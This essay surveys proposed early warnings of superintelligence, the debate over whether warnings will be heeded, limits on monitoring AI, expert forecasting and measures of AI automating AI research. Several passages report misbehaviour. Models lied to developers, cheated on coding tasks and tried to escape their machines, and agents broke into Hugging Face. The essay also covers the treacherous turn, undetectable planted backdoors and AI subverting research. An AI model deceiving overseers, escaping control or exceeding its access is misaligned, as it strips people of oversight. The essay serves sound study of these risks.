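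The first canary has a different weakness. Etzioni assumed that a general system would have to frame each new learning problem for itself. But developers found that a model trained on one very broad problem, predicting the next word of almost any text, picked up thousands of skills nobody had framed as separate problems. AI therefore advanced for at least a few years without reaching this milestone. Developers later began using language models to build agents that design their own experiments.

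Choosing canaries as a group might have avoided some of these mistakes, but agreement has been hard to find. In *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, Wood (2023) asked survey participants which signs would show that an AI was about to move catastrophically beyond human control. The answers he published include refusing commands, seeking power, communicating in code that people cannot read, and making it hard to restore an earlier version of the software. One participant had given up on the Turing test as a canary because of recent progress. Another expected wide adoption and small changes to come before any disaster, and doubted that people would notice the canary.

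One answer in Wood's survey was that an AI would take control of systems outside the scope of its project. OpenAI's agents did something close to that when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People still disagreed about what it meant. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that he debated the incident that autumn with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has long warned about superintelligence, and that they disagreed over whether it was a case of rogue AI or human error.

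### Is there "ample time"?

Etzioni's critics answered him within weeks. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised his claims and noted how much he agreed with the people he was criticising. Etzioni seemed to accept that superintelligence would be very dangerous if nobody prepared for it, and that it would follow human-level AI quickly. Most of the disagreement was therefore about timing. If human-level AI were likely to come sooner than he thought, or if the gap after the canaries were short, his own reasoning would imply that people should start preparing at once.

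Another critic, replying line by line, found a contradiction in the article. Etzioni chose his canaries because their collapse would mean that human-level AI was close, yet he also promised plenty of time after they collapsed. The critic agreed that several of the canaries were good signs that human-level AI was close, and so wanted preparation to begin before they collapsed. The critic also doubted that off-switches and red lines would be enough, because researchers had already described ways that simple versions of both would fail.

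In a reply published as covid-19 was spreading, the same critic compared the argument to cutting a public health agency's budget because no epidemic has started yet. A local outbreak will come before a pandemic, but an agency funded only after the outbreak has no time to hire and train anyone.

Etzioni also compared planning for superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else. The line-by-line critic rejected the comparison, arguing that people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was higher than the chance of such a fire. Englander wasn't sure there was a principled way to separate risks worth planning for from those too unlikely to matter, and he thought AI risk might be a borderline case.

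The replies are right about the central point. "Ample time" means lead time exceeds response time, and Etzioni estimated neither. He gave reasons to think the canaries were far from falling, but those reasons do not bear on what happens after they fall.

Etzioni's side has a good answer, though he didn't give it himself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier general technologies, because firms and institutions take years to adopt anything new. They reject a fast take-off and compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about preparing for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They argue that people will be better able to prepare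 for the next stage when they are closer to it.

This is a reasonable argument against doing everything early, because some kinds of preparation get easier after a milestone is reached. In 2020, nobody could test an off-switch on a system like today's agents, because none existed, and a detailed safety rule written for the AI of that year would probably not have covered the language models that followed. But the argument doesn't apply to preparation that is slow whatever the technology looks like, such as passing laws, negotiating treaties and training inspectors. The critics' comparison with public health works best for this slower work.

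The record since 2020 also gives Etzioni some support. About four years after ChatGPT's release, no one has shown that a superintelligence exists, and catastrophe did not follow within months of the first canary's fall. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as having become a little more useful every month for years, while opinion swung back and forth. Such steady growth gives people repeated chances to react.

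But four years is only a lower limit on the gap, because superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) that experts thought it might arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, the fall of conversation will have given about five years' notice and the Winograd schemas about eight. If it arrives in 2045, the figures will be 23 and 26. We can't tell from the fallen canaries which date is right. The notice before human-level AI, which is what Etzioni promised, would be shorter in either case.

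The answer changes again if we count from the other canaries. Suppose superintelligence came in 2027, while cars still could not drive themselves everywhere and human doctors still ran the clinics. Two of Etzioni's four canaries would have given no warning. Anyone waiting for all four would have been taken by surprise, but acting on the first would have meant starting in 2019, before most people had heard of language models.

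The gradual view also has an exception, which Narayanan himself acknowledges. In his keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He said his general view of AI holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His argument depends on AI spreading slowly through the economy. A company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals, regulators or customers, so recursive self-improvement could be well under way before it showed in any public product.

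## The case that no warning will be recognised in time

Etzioni assumed that when a canary fell, people would agree that it had fallen and start to prepare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already rejected that assumption in an October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thought there might well be signs that AGI was near, but he predicted that no sign short of a working AGI would persuade people in general that it was time to act.

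### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far away for useful safety work and who planned to begin when it came closer. His argument has roughly seven steps:

1. A danger thirty years away can still require work today.
2. Major inventions often look decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people who make them.
3. The date of arrival depends on what the best-informed group knows, and almost everyone else knows less.
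4. Researchers judge the difficulty of AGI by the tools they have now, but those tools will improve.
5. Confident claims that AGI is far off do not come from any working model of progress in AI.
6. People can find an innocent explanation for any sign short of AGI itself.
7. No sign will therefore make it common knowledge that action is due, and people who wait for one will wait too long.

"Common knowledge" has a technical meaning here. Everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

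Yudkowsky started with a point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Anyone who wanted to wait would at least need a timetable for when each preparation should begin. Yudkowsky had not seen one from anyone who advised waiting on AI.

He had asked people how far back they would have to go to reach a time when the entire research community could not do what one student could now do with neural networks in a week. The most common answer was five years. Because tools improve this quickly, a researcher who finds a task painfully difficult today can infer little about how difficult it will be in a decade.

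Yudkowsky's evidence for the fifth step came from a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very distant. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Etzioni later used. He thought that people who could rule out AGI for decades should have had easier predictions ready.

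The panellists' answers have held up better than he expected. By his account the two years ended in about late 2018, and programs reached roughly 90% on the schemas in 2019, so the panellist was right, but only by months. Robots were still not reliably emptying dishwashers by then.

Yudkowsky illustrated the sixth step with the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some people had expected such a victory to show that AGI was closer, but it mostly showed that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky was more worried by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, because its methods were more general. He admitted, though, that others could reasonably say Go was easier than it looked. Researchers raised a similar doubt when programs mastered the Winograd schemas.

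### Smoke and alarms

Yudkowsky used a social psychology experiment to explain why good evidence might not be enough. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke.

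Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the actors. Someone reported it in three (38%) of the eight groups of three real participants. The gap between people alone and these groups was wider early on. After four minutes, 75% of people alone and 12% of groups had reported the smoke, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

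The group result is worse than it first appears, because any of the three members could have reported. If each had behaved like a student alone, at least one would have reported in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Everyone tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, and takes their apparent calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

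In his view, a fire alarm breaks this deadlock, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so people can act on a danger they might otherwise ignore without looking foolish.

He suggested a test of whether people are waiting for evidence or for permission. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50% and considers this too uncertain to act on. The person then imagines that everyone else holds the same estimate and thinks it right to act. If they would now act readily, uncertainty about AGI was not what had stopped them, because their estimate has not changed.

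If he is right, better measurement alone will not solve the problem. A high test score, like smoke, is a sign of danger that people may not act on. Even if a SETI-style institute verified the score perfectly, its announcement could have no effect unless people had already agreed to treat it as an alarm.

### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed with about half of his essay but thought he was wrong about how fire alarms work and how people usually escape danger.

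Alarms often fail to make people leave. Grace described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which participants sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though a smoke alarm was sounding too. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a vest told them to go. She suggested that alarms work partly by waking people up, partly by making an unbearable noise, and largely because some authority has already decided that people must leave when they hear one.

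Grace also doubted that embarrassment about fear explained the original smoke experiment. Many harmless actions are just as hard to take in front of a group, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance. Participants who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Several took it for smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled decades of research on bystanders and found that other people's presence inhibited helping less when the emergency was dangerous. This gives Grace some support, since a real threat may weaken the effect that Yudkowsky relied on.

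She argued that concern builds gradually in ordinary life. One person asks whether anyone else can smell burning, another says yes, and someone goes to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing. Society responds similarly to larger risks. In the 1970s, a few scientists objected to particular genetic engineering experiments, and the argument grew until researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. A small group was also the first to investigate the threat to the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible.

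These cases show that people can act without a common signal, but not that they act quickly enough. Chemists published the ozone hypothesis in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals, in 1987. Thirteen years was fast enough for damage that accumulated over decades. The geneticists moved much faster, but only a small profession had to agree. An AI system that went from worrying to uncontrollable in two years would leave too little time for a response as slow as the one to ozone depletion. Grace wrote in a footnote that she suspected the coordinated moment to act on AI would come too late.

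Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should trigger them and what people should do when they sound. A university official can write an evacuation rule before there is a fire, and students can later obey it, without anyone looking frightened. Grace proposed doing the same for AI. Researchers would choose measurable thresholds before anyone had a reason to dispute them, persuade authorities to agree on precautions, and publish how close AI had come to each threshold.

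Agreeing in advance on thresholds for action is a good answer to Yudkowsky's claim that every sign will be arguable, because people would have the argument beforehand. A building manager can order an evacuation without convincing each resident that there is a fire, but no one has that authority over every AI developer. Several companies have published such thresholds since 2023, and each interprets and can rewrite its own. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to obey. Grace recalled fleeing an Oxford dormitory so often that she had almost stopped worrying about fire.

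### Warning shots

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of his institute, in *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A warning shot is an alarming event that does limited harm and so leaves people able to respond. They answered "maybe", a more cautious position than that of the 2017 essay, and concentrated on whether anyone would use such a warning well.

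Proponents of this view thought that signs would tend to appear first in their least worrying form. By 2025, AI models had lied to their developers, cheated on programming tasks and tried to escape from the computers running them. But they did so only some of the time, often in artificial laboratory tests, and sceptics could say that the models were playing a role. Later attempts would then look like old news, even if they were more competent. The damage also would not necessarily grow in proportion to the danger, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

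They argued that a true superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, developers might say that a smarter AI would have noticed.

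Yudkowsky and Soares drew a comparison with covid-19. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but the two thought even a small chance of this should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses. Five years later such research was continuing in most of the world, although they noted that the United States seemed inclined to end public funding for it.

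They also compared AI developers unfavourably with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft well enough to identify damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line as the probable cause. AI developers train a model rather than design its internal workings, so when it misbehaves they usually retrain it without finding out exactly what went wrong.

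Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that a shock could lead to a strong response if people had prepared one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way. Their position is therefore compatible with Grace's proposal to decide on the response beforehand, but they want a halt to frontier AI development, which is much harder to agree on than an evacuation.

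The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of their argument than anything available in 2025. It happened in a real company's systems, so nobody could dismiss it as a laboratory exercise. Yet Etzioni and Tegmark disagreed over its cause, as Yudkowsky had predicted people would in such cases.

### Can anyone monitor what is emerging?

Yudkowsky thinks people will see warning signs and disagree about them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has a more technical reason for pessimism. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he argues that people cannot reliably foresee some dangerous abilities before a system displays them.

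His case draws on *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. The proof, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

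Even if the proof works, it doesn't show that an early-warning programme would fail. It rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that predictions could still be better than chance. A chess beginner, for example, can predict that a champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. The proof also overlooks the possibility that someone less intelligent than the system could predict its decisions by running a copy of it. Most importantly, the proof applies to systems that are already superintelligent, while an early warning has to come from the weaker systems that precede them.

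The 2024 paper gives a formal definition of monitorability. For a system *A* with possible inputs *I* and possible outputs *O*, an observer tries to predict the advanced capabilities *U*, which are a subset of *O*. Monitoring is then a function

M(A): I → P(U)

where P(U) is the set of all combinations of those capabilities. Ten capabilities give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Yampolskiy treats this number as a sign of how hard prediction is, but a large number of combinations proves nothing by itself. If each of the ten were easy to predict separately, the right combination would be easy to predict too.

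The steps that have been proved come from other researchers. Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann showed that an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program cannot always tell whether the robot will obey a given set of rules in every interaction. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test will find. That result is alarming for anyone who buys a model from a trainer they don't trust. Neither result prevents an honest developer from measuring how well its own model writes software or designs an experiment.

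Yampolskiy asserts most of the rest or argues for it by analogy. He cites Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop, to argue that good behaviour proves little. Nobody has proved that this scenario must happen. He also compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle because, he says, one has to stop a system from learning to assess it. Developers can do that by saving a copy of the system during training and testing the copy. He also writes that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition", which assumes the point in dispute.

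Yampolskiy's argument about untested abilities is strong. Some researchers have found that abilities which seemed to appear suddenly in large models already existed in weaker form in smaller ones, so careful testing could have revealed them earlier. Yampolskiy replies that this helps only with abilities that someone thought to test for. A developer may learn about a model's skill after release, when a user happens to ask for it. He concedes that people may be able to predict some specific capabilities, and he describes an AI "observatory" that would pool evidence from developers and researchers. His argument therefore supports widening the search more than giving up.

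### How well do experts judge what is near?

Yudkowsky's best-known examples of poor foresight are about inventors. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later, he oversaw the first one at the University of Chicago. Most people learned about atomic weapons only when they read about Hiroshima.

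Yudkowsky thought that experts say things like "fifty years" whenever they can't see how to build something, whether the invention is fifty years away or two. If they are equally likely to say it in either case, hearing it gives no information about the date.

These cases do not show how often experts err in this direction, because he chose inventions that did arrive. In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, but more than seventy years later no power station runs on fusion. In Fermi's case, his colleague Leo Szilard had thought a chain reaction possible since 1933, and in August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that it might lead to a bomb. The US government began to act, slowly at first, while the experts still disagreed.

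The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, ran a fairer test. In 2022 it asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, about AI and other risks. In 2025 it compared their forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the average probability each group gave to four results that AI systems achieved by mid-2025.

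| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median specialist had expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress over only three years, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But the four results are not independent, since all of them depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. They also expected some climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen, to advance faster than those technologies did, so they did not underestimate technology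 in general.

Yudkowsky cited a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, led by Grace. The survey asked one randomly chosen group when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the group gave an even chance of this within 44 years. It asked the other respondents when every occupation would be automated, and they gave an even chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as evidence that the respondents had no real model behind their answers.

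Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey twice. In 2022, the first question's date for an even chance was 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers evidently respond to new evidence, as Grace's account of growing concern would predict. But a thirteen-year change in about one year suggests that the earlier date rested on little evidence, and the answers to the two questions were still 69 years apart.

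Many forecasts have also predicted advances too early. Herbert Simon's prediction of 1960 was one. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ them. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Even the cautious respondents to the 2016 survey gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. The same respondents expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, and it could do so around three years earlier.

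How much anyone could improve on this record depends on how inventions happen. Suppose somebody rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the correct forecast is an average of twenty more rolls. AGI would surprise even perfect forecasters in the same way if it depends on a single insight that could come at any time. If it comes from many small improvements, they can follow a trend. Progress since 2017 has looked more like the second case, with the tasks that AI can complete growing steadily longer and more complex. But turning that trend into a date requires knowing how long and complex the tasks must become before a system counts as AGI, and nobody has established that.

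## The case for watching how much AI research is done by AI

Some writers avoid the dispute over what counts as AGI by watching the automation of AI research, in which AI systems design, build and test new AI systems. They expect this automation to come before superintelligence and to cause it.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) treats this as a practical possibility, though not a certainty. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

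Automated research differs from Etzioni's canaries because AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion unless it is doing a large part of the research. Driverless cars, one of his canaries, could arrive late, or never, without delaying superintelligence, since nobody needs one to build a better model.

AI research may also be automated early. It happens mostly on computers and often has clear measures of success, and the companies doing it know the work well and gain an advantage by automating it. They can also use a better model to help develop the next one almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

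AI could greatly increase the amount of research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of research. At that rate, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ only thousands. The researchers say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and their estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

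### A simple model of the loop

Better AI raises research output, which produces better AI. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so the research gets harder over time. Whether AI progress speeds up by itself depends on how quickly that happens.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research. If the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, it takes the same time. If it needs more than that, progress slows, and if it needs less, progress speeds up. The table shows an example of each case, starting from a doubling that takes six months.

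| Doubling of software quality | Work grows 2.5 times per doubling | Work grows 1.6 times per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 7.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 3rd | 9.4 months | 3.8 months |
| 4th | 11.7 months | 3.1 months |
| 5th | 14.6 months | 2.5 months |
| Total | about 4 years | about 20 months |

AI does all the research in both columns, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion, as Good thought it would.

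Economists describe the balance with *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. It is about 0.76 in the slowing case and 1.47 in the accelerating one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on the history of three areas of AI research, were between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large. In one area the 90% range ran from 0.38 to 2.7, which is compatible with both columns of the table. The estimates may also be too high, because the number of chips was growing quickly in the same years and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on the extra chips.

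With the average of those estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. If this continued, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, which is impossible, so the formula must stop working before then. Nobody knows whether it would stop working before or after superintelligence.

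### What could slow the loop

The table leaves out several obstacles. Researchers have to test ideas on computers, and a small experiment may not show what will work in a very large model. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software alone probably couldn't produce an explosion. They describe the evidence on this as mixed.

A training run can also take three months or more, however many researchers there are. This matters because, as Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows, growth cannot run towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without this.

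Some jobs may remain with people for a long time. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, a reprint from The Economist, gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Such predictions are risky, though, since designing new algorithms seemed safer from automation than most jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began to do it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects a more general kind of friction, in which adding agents to a problem produces more and more repetition, making progress look closer to linear than exponential.

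Even a strong loop might not lead to superintelligence, which has to be good at almost everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough, because AI might become superb at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work where success is hard to measure. Someone watching only the research would then raise a false alarm about superintelligence, although the AI could still be dangerous.

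### How strong is the loop now?

The most careful attempt to measure the loop is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping a programmer to AI designing its successor alone, and two of the economists complain in a METR (2026) post that this has caused a lot of confusion. The paper therefore studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more people or chips.

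The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. It goes roughly like this:

1. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both tripled annually. Each doubling of effort has therefore bought about one doubling of efficiency, so *r* is about 1.
2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point has to add about 15%.

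Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has added to productivity in practice. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting it would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same period.

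According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be only about 4% per point. But the threshold is uncertain too. If *r* is 1.39, the average that Chan, Winter and colleagues used, the threshold falls to about 11%, although the two papers count research effort slightly differently. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but nobody can say by how much.

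The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on data from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models finished real research tasks without help. The models finished 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could finish 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that limit was no higher in July than over the year as a whole. On METR's coding tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of about three hours at the same success rate.

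This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI works alone. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still save a researcher most of a day. The trend could also be flat because staff gave the models harder tasks as the models improved.

Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but METR later guessed that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). The same article describes an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics. AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, yet it was producing major proofs in 2026, and he expects a similar jump in research. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could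 be doing the same.

### The indicators and what they miss

Most of the available figures come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published more such evidence that September. The table gives the main series and a public benchmark, PostTrainBench.

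| Indicator | Earlier value | Latest value | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Self-reported |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" | About 1%, early 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Self-reported |
| PostTrainBench score | 9.9%, September 2025 | 44.7%, August 2026 | Developer's result, which the benchmark's authors checked |
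| Length of research task that OpenAI's models finish 80% of the time without help | About 15 minutes, January to July 2026 | About 15 minutes, July 2026 | Self-reported; Naam's reading of OpenAI's data |
| Productivity gain that staff attribute to AI | Unclear, early 2025 | About 4 times, Anthropic, 2026 | Staff's own estimates |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to understand and probably the least useful now. It has little room left to rise, and it doesn't show whether the code was worth writing. Programming is also only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher becomes at most twice as fast.

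Anthropic's measure of the work Claude "leads" covers more than code. It counts work that Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision, so a rise from 1% to 26% in about half a year is a large change. But Anthropic chose the categories and says it used its own models to make the ratings. The share could also rise because the company took on more of the work that Claude does well. Naam points out that Anthropic recorded no tasks in the highest category, where AI works autonomously.

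A fixed training task is better for comparing models over time, since anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. One version measures how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods had made this about 700 times faster by 2026. The speedup shows how quickly the field is advancing, but people made much of the progress. PostTrainBench gives an AI a small existing model to improve, which isolates what AI can do. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, reported the latest score, which came from a system called Locus running on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 34.1% without Locus, so some of the gain came from the software around the model.

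Such tests don't cover the choice of which problem to work on, and a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one. AI systems also tend to be better at these tasks than at the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but often fail at complex debugging.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead. *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI set the goal and judged whether it had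 met it, and reaching a milestone does not show how fast progress is afterwards.

Staff surveys come closest to measuring what matters, which is how much AI speeds up research, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

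### Better measures

None of these figures measures whether the loop can sustain itself. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI and still find each improvement harder to get than the last, while a company that keeps people in charge of everything could have a strong loop.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes testing the loop directly. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps to build a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work. The paper counts this as recursive self-improvement only if the gain continues from one system to the next. The test is sensible, but companies would have to record how much work each improvement took.

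Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. OpenAI released one such figure in July 2026, when it said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders cannot tell how large that share has become without knowing the starting share. The economists also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether a shortage of chips would hold back a much larger AI workforce.

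*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest proposal for standard metrics. It lists 14, including how researchers spend their time, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often AI tries to subvert the research. Several measure whether people can still oversee the work, which a productivity figure leaves out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues do not think any single metric is reliable and want people to read them together. For example, a company using AI for more important decisions while finding more defects in AI's work would be more worrying than either change alone.

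### Who should do the measuring?

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jack Clark and Jess Whittlestone, who had helped develop the method for choosing canaries, argued that governments should measure AI progress themselves. AI was changing faster than governments could regulate it, and Clark and Whittlestone thought a permanent system for measuring its abilities and effects would help officials notice threats early. A government with its own measurements also depends less on what companies choose to publish.

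This works well for released models, which a government laboratory can test at any time. It works less well for automated research, because companies use their best models internally first and the evidence is in their private records. The September 2026 paper, which Clark also signed, therefore makes visibility inside the companies its first policy priority. It proposes that governments consider requiring standard reports on automation, the pace of progress and any incidents, and placing independent auditors inside some companies.

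The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as limits on how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period, or procedures for pausing particular research at a data centre. The third is to prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans and stronger safeguards against anyone using AI to seize power. The paper recommends that governments prepare these measures in advance, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

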